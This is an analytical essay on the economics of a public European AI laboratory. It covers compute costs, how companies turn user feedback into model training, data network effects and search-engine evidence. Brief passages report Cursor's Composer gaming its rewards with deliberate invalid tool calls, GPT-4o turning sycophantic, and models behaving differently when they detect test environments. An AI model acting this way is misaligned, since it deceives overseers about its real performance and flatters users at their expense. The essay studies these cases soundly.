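*Building CERN for AI*, a more ambitious proposal from the think tank CFG, estimates that a public European AI laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is about $34 billion to $40 billion, or $11.4 billion to $13.3 billion a year, at the exchange rate in the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

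Anthropic's spending on compute is a useful comparison for European funding. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year, to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $11.9 billion a year at that rate. The table uses $11.9 billion for Anthropic's first year, applies three alternative growth rates to the next two years, and divides the European funding evenly across all three years.

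| Growth in the company's research compute | Company's spending over three years | European budget as a share of it | Share in the third year alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 billion | 96% to 112% | 96% to 112% |
| Doubles each year | $83 billion | 41% to 48% | 24% to 28% |
| Grows fivefold each year | $368 billion | 9% to 11% | About 4% |

If Anthropic stopped growing, the European laboratory could match its research compute, which is a surprisingly good result for a public project. But even if Anthropic only doubled in size each year, the laboratory would have about a quarter of the company's research compute by its third year.

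The comparison is rough and mostly makes the laboratory look better funded than it would be. CFG's sum has to cover salaries, buildings and everything else, while Anthropic's figure covers only compute. Anthropic's total compute bill also jumped again in the third quarter. But a laboratory that bought its chips would still own them after the three years, and Anthropic's figure includes some use of Claude by its own staff that has little to do with research.

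The bottom row, which has Anthropic spending $296 billion on research compute in the third year, is not a forecast. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. If about two-thirds of that went to research, as in early 2026, the research share would be nearly $70 billion. The doubling row, which reaches $47 billion in its third year, is the closest of the three to that figure and may be somewhat low.

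### Ability to pay, reliability and speed

Europe could afford any of these sums. To match the company in the doubling row, its governments would need about €73 billion over three years, which is a little over twice the top of CFG's range and less than 0.2% of the EU's economic output. But in the fivefold row, the third year would cost more than the EU's entire annual budget, though for the United States it would be about 4% of federal spending, close to NASA's share in 1966. The argument that a project without products must fall behind is therefore wrong if it means that governments couldn't afford to keep up.

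Public money could also be safer than a company's income. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company like his could go bankrupt if it planned for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold (Hindustan Times). Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) explains that the company is at risk because it owes fixed payments for years ahead, while much of its income depends on how much customers use its products. Investors can also change their minds. The Paypers reported that their estimates of Anthropic's value fell for weeks before its listing, in some cases to $1.1 trillion. A public project that already had its money could keep training through a crash, and might be able to buy chips cheaply from companies that couldn't.

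Anthropic's listing succeeded despite widespread talk of a bubble and a fall of more than 11% in the Nasdaq index since early October (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). In one week the company raised around three times what CFG wants for its laboratory's first three years. Governments also depend on investors. In 2022, a fall in the price of British government bonds forced Britain to abandon a set of tax cuts. A crash in AI shares would reduce tax receipts and make an expensive AI project look foolish at the same time, so public funding might depend on the market more than it appears to.

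The yearly budget cycle hurts a public project most by delaying its money. An official who drafted a budget request in the spring of 2025 and wanted to match Anthropic would have aimed at $1.20 billion of research compute per half-year. The money could not have arrived before October 2026, by which time the target had grown about fivefold. Legislatures can act faster when they are frightened enough. In March 2020, the United States enacted more than $2 trillion of pandemic relief two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. But a public AI project could hardly rely on emergencies for its funding every year.

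The project's founders could instead ask for several years' money at the start, in an appropriation that never expires. This would let the project sign long contracts and protect it from stopgap spending bills, but the founders would have to guess how fast the companies would grow. If Congress put $83 billion into such a fund because it expected Anthropic's research compute to double each year, and the compute grew fivefold each year instead, a project that tried to keep up would run out of money about two weeks into the third year.

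## How do companies turn people's use into better models?

Customers give a company both money and a record of what people ask for and how they react to the answers. A public project with a guaranteed budget would still lack that record. How much this matters depends on which skills companies use the record to improve and whether developers can teach models the same skills in other ways.

### What people's use reveals

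Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer, are fairly easy to interpret but rare. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

People react to a model's answers even when they don't rate them. A programmer accepts a suggested line of code or keeps typing, and someone who gets a poor answer rephrases the question or closes the window. Much of the research on such reactions uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with OpenAI's models, gathered by offering people free access in exchange for the records. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that in 26.5% of the messages people wrote there, they tried an earlier request again and gave the model some hint of what had been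 missing. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, applied a stricter test to follow-up messages alone and counted 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a person who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up.

People's requests are useful even if nobody reacts to the answers, because they help developers choose training and test questions that resemble real ones. Some requests are attempts at misuse, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lists better detection of harmful content, with fewer false alarms, as one reason for wanting people's chats.

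Live use also lets a company compare two versions of a model. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns each user to one version and measures which does better. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. The number of characters kept is probably the better measure, because people sometimes accept a suggestion and then delete it.

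Measuring rare signals takes a lot of traffic. When Han and colleagues tested a version of Meta's chatbot that had learned from hearts, they gave each version at least a million prompts. Even then, a 9.7% rise in hearts was only just distinguishable from chance. A small pilot service could find obvious failures, but it couldn't measure improvements of this size.

### From one comparison to a changed model

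Suppose a person sees two answers to the same question, A and B, and prefers B. A developer needs to generalise from that choice, because the assistant will go on to write answers that nobody has compared. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. The usual training method uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

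```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

*P*(A beats B) is the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B, *r*_A and *r*_B are the two answers' scores, and *e* is a constant of about 2.718. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. But the person chose B, which had a predicted chance of only 31%. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, which is 1.17 here and would have been 0.37 if the person had chosen A. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. If this lowers A's score to 1.0 and raises B's to 0.6, A's predicted chance falls to 60%. After many thousands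 of comparisons, the model can usually predict choices that were not in its training data.

Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes several answers to a new question, and the reward model might score them 2, 1 and 0. Training makes the answer that scored 2 more likely and the one that scored 0 less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the original assistant:

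```
reward = score − β × ln(new probability / old probability)
```

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the answer that scored 2 has become four times as likely, its reward drops to about 1.3. A reward model makes more mistakes on answers unlike those it learned from. Without the penalty, the assistant would drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

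A heart or a thumbs-up rates only one answer, so it doesn't provide a pair to compare. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict how likely an answer was to receive a heart. Jin and colleagues made pairs by having a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in line with the person's follow-up, then treating the rewrite as the preferred answer.

Newer methods learn more directly from a person's follow-up message. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model re-evaluates its answer using that message, and training makes words that no longer fit less likely, such as filler when the person has asked for a direct reply. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that extracts training signals from corrections and repeated questions while an assistant keeps working.

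### InstructGPT: customers' questions, contractors' judgements

Customers wrote most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and OpenAI paid contractors to judge the model's answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took the prompts mainly from the Playground, a web page where customers of OpenAI's paid API could try out its models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They left out data from customers who had built the API into their own products.

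A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers for 33,000. OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts, all from customers, for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, 85% of the time over GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

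These are small numbers. OpenAI used no more than 200 prompts from any one customer, and a free public service could collect 77,000 prompts very quickly. The contractors also wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 the kind of instructions OpenAI needed.

Realistic questions seemed to matter. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on public collections of academic language tasks, the resulting models won less than 30% of comparisons against a baseline, while InstructGPT won 73% against the same baseline. The comparison favours InstructGPT because it had gone through more kinds of training and the test questions came from OpenAI's own customers. But it is decent evidence that developers who don't know what people will ask can spend effort on the wrong tasks.

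### Cursor: training on live decisions

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, goes much further and trains directly on what its customers do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so a suggestion earns more than showing nothing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

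The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out bad ones. That makes an editor much less annoying, but it isn't evidence that the model became better at difficult programming.

Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current version of the model. Every update makes earlier reactions less useful, so an archive of old decisions wouldn't have worked as well. With more than 400 million requests a day, the company could release a version and collect enough reactions for the next update within two hours.

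In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These improvements are modest, and Composer had already learned most of its skills in simulated coding environments.

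Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid low scores. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers caught both problems and changed the rewards. A public project that trained on live use would also need people to find and fix such problems.

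Its successor, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on an independent coding index when those two models ran at lower reasoning settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But user feedback explains only part of Composer's performance. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* reports that Cursor built it on an open model and then specialised it for its customers.

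### How much do ordinary conversations teach?

Most conversations give a developer less reliable evidence than coding, where programmers can often see whether the code works, but some researchers have still found them useful for training. Peng and colleagues extracted 186,000 reactions from WildChat and used them to train reward models. The larger one scored 69.7% on a difficult test of choosing correct answers over ones that were only well presented, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model in their comparison. On a more general test it scored 86%, about nine points below the best.

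The reactions needed careful cleaning. People often complained when a model rightly refused a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints recognised correct refusals only 28.5% of the time. After the researchers corrected 572 of these labels, a tiny share of the total, the figure rose to 90.4%. But the corrected reward model's score for recognising when a harmless request deserved an answer fell from 97% to 72%.

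Jin and colleagues found something similar. When they trained on rewritten answers without filtering out the bad ones, the model's win rate on a test of personal preferences rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points with filtering. The filter was a reward model, so the developer needed a fairly good way to judge answers before it could learn much from users.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training a model on what people had complained about helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Praise was also risky to train on, because in one of their two collections of conversations, many of the requests that led to praise came from people encouraging a model to break its safety rules.

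A user also can't report a failure they haven't noticed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated up to a year of daily work by small models that trained each night on the attempts a judge had approved. In one test, the simulated customers saw only the conversation and couldn't check whether the assistant had completed the task. Even when a judge read their reactions correctly, 80% of the attempts it approved for training were failures, because the customers had politely thanked the assistant. The models were tiny and the customers artificial, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT. But the same problem probably occurs there, and it is likely to be worst in areas such as medicine and law, where a layperson can't easily judge the answer.

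### The GPT-4o flattery episode

Users can also recognise a bad answer and like it anyway. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

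The usual tests didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user data and released the update anyway. It began to roll back the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, and the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

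Meta's experiment with hearts gives cleaner evidence, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight of that one signal. At the highest weight, hearts rose by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, while the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The model also began to say goodbye for no reason, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

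A public project without users would avoid this temptation, but it would also lose a way of finding mistakes. OpenAI recognised the flattery within days of release, partly from users' feedback. However, its own testers had noticed something wrong before the release, and the company had no specific test for flattery. A project that took its testers' concerns seriously could therefore catch many such faults without releasing anything.

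### Which conversations may companies train on?

Companies can't freely train on everything their customers type. Since August 2025, Anthropic has asked people on its free, Pro and Max plans whether it may use their new chats and coding sessions for training. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. The change doesn't apply to commercial products, which include Claude for Work, Claude for Government and API access, even when bought through a cloud company. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic doesn't train on those customers' data by default, and OpenAI has had a similar default for its API since 2023.

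By default, then, Anthropic gets no conversations for training from its sales through cloud marketplaces, which make up nearly half of its revenue. It can still learn from these customers' complaints and from which models they buy, but much less than it could from millions of transcripts.

Claude was already one of the best models for programming before Anthropic asked consumers for general permission to train on their chats. Anthropic had ratings that people chose to send and feedback from its customers and staff, but it evidently didn't need a huge archive of private conversations to build a frontier coding model. This is encouraging for a government, which would face stricter questions about privacy.

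### Training without public users

Training models in mathematics and programming depends least on the public, because a computer can check many of the answers. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the right format and no human ratings. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. GitHub has used a related method for Copilot, in which an automatic grader judges suggested edits, so Copilot can learn from code for which nobody has labelled the right answer. But a model trained this way learns to satisfy the check, and code can pass every test and still be difficult for the next programmer to understand.

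Simulated work environments extend this to longer tasks. The developer gives the model a goal and a simulated computer with files and programs, then scores the result. Jackson and colleagues say this has worked very well for programming, since a computer is fairly easy to imitate, but that it is much harder to simulate the person who gives the instructions. The simulation also has to be realistic, because models can sometimes detect a fake environment and behave differently in it, as a researcher explains in the interview published by Sequoia Capital. A public project could build such environments without customers, and government departments could supply realistic tasks for them.

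Paid experts are better suited to work that requires judgement, such as legal advice or medical explanations, because they can check facts that a user would have to take on trust. When Meta experimented with hearts, it still relied on annotators' comparisons for the helpfulness and safety parts of its training. Experts can also help to train reasoning. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in which people had already marked the faulty steps, and simulated a user who pointed to the error without correcting it. Training a small model on these exchanges raised its average on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

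However, experts must be paid for every judgement, and they don't ask the same questions as the public. On a measure of how varied requests are, WildChat scored 0.865 and an older set of paid comparisons scored 0.751. A newer set, HelpSteer2, scored 0.848, but most of its questions came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. A public project could also pay experts to judge answers to questions from published conversations, although those conversations would gradually become outdated.

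The cheapest feedback comes from other models, which can judge or rewrite answers on almost any subject. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model replace answers that users had complained about, once after seeing the complaint and once after seeing only the original question. A reward model that was also shown the complaint preferred the answer informed by it 48% of the time, so the user's feedback gave the stronger model no clear advantage.

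This works less well at the frontier, where a developer may have no stronger model to learn from. In Kongsilp's simulations, small models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Large models are better judges, but they can also share blind spots with the models they train. Regular checks against verified results or expert opinion would reduce that risk.

None of these sources fully replaces the public for learning how a model should interact with people, such as what tone to take, when to interrupt and what a vague request probably means. Meta's largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and Cursor's Tab learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. A public project that wanted to build a popular everyday assistant would be at a serious disadvantage without this feedback. For one focused mostly on mathematics, software and science,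 automatic checks and good experts would probably cover most of what it needed.

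## Does having more users create an advantage that feeds on itself?

A company that learns from its users may pull further ahead of its rivals, but its lead could also stay the same size, or shrink as it has less left to learn. Economists call it a data network effect when a product gets better for everyone as more people use it, because its maker learns from their data. In an ordinary network effect, people value the other users directly, as they do on a messaging service.

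A data network effect feeds on itself only if four conditions hold. People's use of the product must produce data that the company is allowed to learn from. That data must noticeably improve the product, and the improvement must attract more users. Rivals must also have no other good way to get similar data.

A simple series shows how much the strength of these links matters. Suppose a company gains 100 users and learns enough from them to attract 100*g* more, who in turn help it attract 100*g*², and so on. If *g* is below 1, the gains add up to:

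```
total gain = first gain × (1 + g + g² + ...) = first gain / (1 − g)
```

With *g* at 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain from 100 users to 200, but with *g* at 0.01 it adds only one user. Growth sustains itself only if *g* is at least 1, and even then it stops when the company runs out of people to attract.

### Two theories of data and competition

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price over many periods. Each product is worth what it would be without any user data, plus what its maker has learned from past customers, up to a limit. The firm that makes the better offer in a period serves every customer and gets all the data. Its lead then grows, and it keeps winning.

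However, the firm that starts with more data doesn't always win. In an invented example, the incumbent's product is worth 14 to each customer in every period and can't improve. The entrant's is worth 10, but one period of data would raise it to 16. The entrant can win by taking a loss of 4 per customer in the first period, after which it earns 2 per customer in every later period. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, those later profits are worth 18 today, which is more than the initial loss.

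A government could afford a loss like that more easily than most entrants. But the strategy works only if the government's product would eventually be better than the incumbent's, and free access can't guarantee that.

In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) are much more pessimistic about small firms. In their model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality, and improvements cost less for the firm with more user data. The leader can therefore match any improvement the smaller firm makes for less money. The smaller firm foresees this and stops investing, and the leader then has little reason to invest either. The market tips to one firm from almost any initial difference in quality, and the loser never recovers more than a negligible share.

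This result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the leader would eventually run out of improvements, and a smaller firm that still had some customers could catch up. A limit seems realistic for much of what AI companies learn from ordinary users, such as the right tone or when to ask a question. General capability may have no foreseeable limit, but developers improve it largely with compute, and user data doesn't lower the price of chips.

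The model's other prediction also fits AI badly so far. ChatGPT had by far the largest audience of any AI assistant in 2023 and 2024, yet investors kept funding Anthropic, and OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns. Perhaps the market hasn't tipped yet, but in that case the loop is working slowly.

### What a hundredfold lead in users is worth

The size of the advantage depends on how quickly errors fall as data accumulates. In many machine-learning tasks, the error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data:

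```
error = a × N^(−b)
```

*N* is the amount of data, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how steeply the error falls. Suppose that one developer has 100 times as many users as another, and therefore 100 times as much data, and that the smaller developer's assistant fails on 10% of requests.

| | Steep curve (*b* = 0.5) | Flat curve (*b* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller developer's error | 10% | 10% |
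| Larger developer's error | 1% | 7.9% |
| Extra data needed to halve the error | 4 times as much | About a million times as much |

Both exponents are assumptions rather than measurements of a real assistant. On the steep curve, the smaller developer would probably never catch up without more users. On the flat curve, it needs to cut its errors by about a fifth in some other way, perhaps with a larger model or better expert judgements.

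Even where the curve is nearly flat, small improvements can matter in long tasks. If an assistant has a 1% chance of failing at each of 50 steps, and the failures are independent, it finishes about 61% of tasks without an error. Cutting the failure rate by the same fifth, to 0.8%, raises this to 67%. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of driver-assistance systems, which may reach 90% accuracy with moderate use but need far more use to reach 99.99%. The last few percentage points are worth the most because they make the system safe.

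The same article describes how a data advantage can disappear. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each customer's voice, which favoured established products such as Dragon. Researchers then used existing databases to train systems that could recognise almost anyone's speech, and many companies entered the market. AI developers also have substitutes for user data, including paid experts and automatic checks.

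### What web search shows

Search engines are the best-studied case because each click is some evidence of which result a person found useful. The studies reach different conclusions, partly because they cover engines of very different sizes.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied two changes that followed pressure from European privacy regulators. Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search records from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing went from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If keeping records for less time had made their results worse, more people should have gone on to another search page. British traffic data showed no detectable increase in people doing so, compared with engines that hadn't changed their policies at the time.

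This is weaker evidence against data network effects than it first appears. The changes mainly removed information that linked searches to individuals, such as IP addresses, so the engines could probably still count which results people clicked. The estimates also became less precise over longer periods. Six months after Bing's change, the margin of error was wide enough to include an increase of about 0.2 percentage points in visits to the average search site, or roughly a quarter of its usual traffic from the engines. In 2011, Yahoo went back to keeping search logs for 18 months because it wanted more data for personalisation.

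*Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020), which also used Yahoo's data, found that search results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it. Their later article, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), found that the search engine learned more efficiently across users when it had more data on each of them. A company with more data on each user may therefore learn more from the same number of searches. Both studies are observational, so it is harder to separate the effect of data from other differences between searches.

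*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment. In April 2020 Cliqz, a small German search engine, ran 5,000 real queries through the same algorithm while varying how much of its click data the algorithm could use, from 0.1% to all of it. People rated a sample of the results without knowing which engine had produced them.

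For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. These queries each came up only about once a week but together made up 74% of traffic. The experiment could only take data away, so it doesn't show whether more data would have brought Cliqz level with Google. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

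Klein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a small Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's autocomplete suggestions. Its users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often, even though the engine could adjust to the loss.

### Better results don't necessarily win users

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested more of the loop by measuring both what Bing learns from data and how people choose between Bing and Google. To measure the learning, they followed almost 44,000 new search terms in Bing's records. The share of searches that led to a click rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches, so each doubling of the data raised the share by a similar amount.

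Increasing the number of earlier searches from 1 to 5,000 added about 6.1 percentage points. By their formula, the first 70 searches added 2.7 of those points and the next 4,930 added 3.4. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to only 24.8%.

The second part was a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users. For some of the Google users who were paid to try Bing, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. This reduced Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points. People noticed that the results were worse, but many apparently didn't care enough to stop using Bing.

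Allcott and colleagues combine the two parts and calculate that feedback from data would strengthen the effect of other changes in market share by only about 1%, which corresponds to a *g* of about 0.01 in the series above. In their simulation, Google's market share would stay at 88.9% if it had to share its data. They call this part of their work speculative because it rests on strong assumptions, but sharing still had little effect when they assumed the largest response to quality that their data allowed.

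Lack of experience with Bing mattered much more. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% moved to Bing. Of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept using it afterwards. People may likewise never find out that a public assistant has become good enough.

The results for Cliqz and Bing can be reconciled because Bing already had a great deal of data, while Cliqz had very little, and on a logarithmic curve the earliest data helps the most. A public project without users would be in a worse position than Cliqz. It would learn a lot from its first million users, but probably much less from the next hundred million.

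Language models may also need fewer examples of each rare request. A search engine learns a lot from clicks on the same or similar queries, whereas a language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before. It is therefore risky to apply the search engine curves, especially the steep part for rare queries, directly to AI assistants.

### The order to share Google's data

A US court has tried to weaken the loop. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people interact with its results. He rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data sharing during the appeal, so the order has so far provided little evidence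 of how much shared data helps competitors.

Economists disagree about how much such an order would help. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing data removes the cost advantage that makes the market tip. Klein and colleagues think sharing is necessary to increase competition but probably not enough. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, warn that smaller firms may try less hard to attract customers if they expect to receive the leader's data.

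That last objection would matter less for a public project that isn't trying to win customers. It could learn from shared records without first building a popular product. But a list of searches and clicks wouldn't show how people correct an AI assistant over a long conversation. Hagiu and Wright mention a similar mismatch at x.ai, which made an assistant for arranging meetings by email. Its founder argued that Google's emails and calendars weren't useful data for the task because none of them recorded a person negotiating with an AI agent.

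### Has the largest audience produced the best model?

ChatGPT's large audience hasn't kept OpenAI permanently in the lead. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. xAI's Grok 3 reached the top in February 2025, about two years after the company was founded, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it the following month. OpenAI returned to the top several times in this period.

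These changes are decent evidence that user data doesn't determine who has the best model, but they don't show that it is useless. The leading companies all have many users, so they may have reached the point where additional users help less, and differences in compute or research could hide a modest benefit from feedback. Chatbot Arena also measures which answers people like rather than how well a model can do difficult work.

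The loop seems weak at a different point for consumers than for businesses. Ordinary ChatGPT users supply a lot of conversations, but hundreds of millions of them stayed while other companies' models led the rankings. Businesses respond more to quality, and their spending helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in revenue in 2026. But their API data stays out of training by default, so they contribute relatively little to improving the next model.

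Programming is the main exception. Programmers often change tools when a better model appears, and coding products such as Cursor can train on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. If a self-reinforcing advantage develops in AI, it will probably appear in programming first.

Memory could make people less willing to switch assistants. An assistant that remembers someone's work and preferences becomes more useful to that person, who would have to explain everything again elsewhere. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, expects a similar effect in businesses that customise a model, because the model improves as employees use it, but does not measure the effect. Companies can also make switching easier. Anthropic, for example, lets people import into Claude what another assistant remembers about them.

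This kind of learning would make it harder for a public assistant to win over existing ChatGPT users. But it gives a company no direct advantage with new customers, because what an assistant stores about one person doesn't improve its answers for another or make the underlying model better at mathematics.

### Better products and more capable models

The evidence that use improves products is fairly strong for both search engines and coding tools such as Cursor. The improvement usually slows as data accumulates, so a public service with a few million users might get much of the benefit. It would probably still do worse than larger services on unusual requests.

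The evidence that use improves models' general capability is much weaker. Rivals with far fewer users than OpenAI have repeatedly produced models as good as its own, and developers can train models in mathematics and programming without public feedback.

The two may become harder to separate as companies sell agents that do long tasks. A model trained on records of where an agent failed on a real engineering project, and how an expert fixed the mistake, could learn skills that it would use in many other tasks. Such records are scarcer than chat conversations and harder to buy, so a company that collected many of them, with its customers' permission, might gain a more lasting advantage than OpenAI has gained from ChatGPT's audience.

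## Have developers with little revenue come close to the frontier?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about three months before it released ChatGPT. GPT-4 was the best model available when it came out in March 2023, and OpenAI's revenue for 2022 was reportedly under $30 million. So a developer could reach the frontier at that time with very little revenue.

The table adds nine later or less successful cases. Some developers had only just begun to sell, some relied on money from a parent company or investors, and the last four were public or non-profit.

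| Developer and model | Source of money | Revenue and users at the time | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Distance behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (trained by August 2022) | Mainly Microsoft | Under $30 million in 2022; no ChatGPT yet | 21 | None on release |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | Investors, mainly Amazon and Google | $41 million in 2023 | Undisclosed | None |
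| DeepSeek, V3.2 (December 2025) | Its founder's hedge fund | About $7 million in 2025; a popular free app | 4.2 | About 8 months |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | Investors | About $140 million in the next six months | 4.4 | About 8 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | Run rate under $100 million | 5.8 | About 6 months |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors, about $7 billion | No product | Undisclosed | Unknown |
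| BigScience, BLOOM (July 2022) | French public supercomputer | No sales | 0.4 | About 2 years |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Falcon 180B (September 2023) | Government of Abu Dhabi | Few or no sales | 3.8 | 6 to 10 months |
| Swiss universities, Apertus 70B (September 2025) | Swiss public funds | Few or no sales | 6.3 | 2½ to 3 years on a broad exam |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 32B (November 2025) | Donations and research grants | No sales | 1.1 | About a year in mathematics |

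The compute column gives the number of arithmetic operations in the main training run. Where nobody has published a better estimate, the figure comes from a standard rule, 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The distances for the three Chinese companies are based on the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which combines many tests into one score. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5, and OpenAI's o3, released about seven and a half months earlier, scored 147.3. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the distances could be wrong by a few months. The other rows are rougher still because they rely on single tests or the developers' own comparisons.

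### Companies before they had sales

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, over three times the company's revenue in the year it was trained. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly another $2 billion by 2021. Anthropic was in a similar position when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024.

Both companies had some customers. OpenAI had sold access to its models since 2020 and had used customers' prompts to help train InstructGPT. After GPT-4's main training run, it spent six months adjusting the model, partly using lessons from ChatGPT. The main run is therefore good evidence that a developer could build a frontier model without much revenue, but the finished product is weaker evidence that a developer could manage without users.

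The bigger problem with these examples is their age. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that costs at the frontier grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, $100 million would become between $1.6 billion and $15 billion in four years. Investors might still pay that much, but few governments have offered anything like it for a single model.

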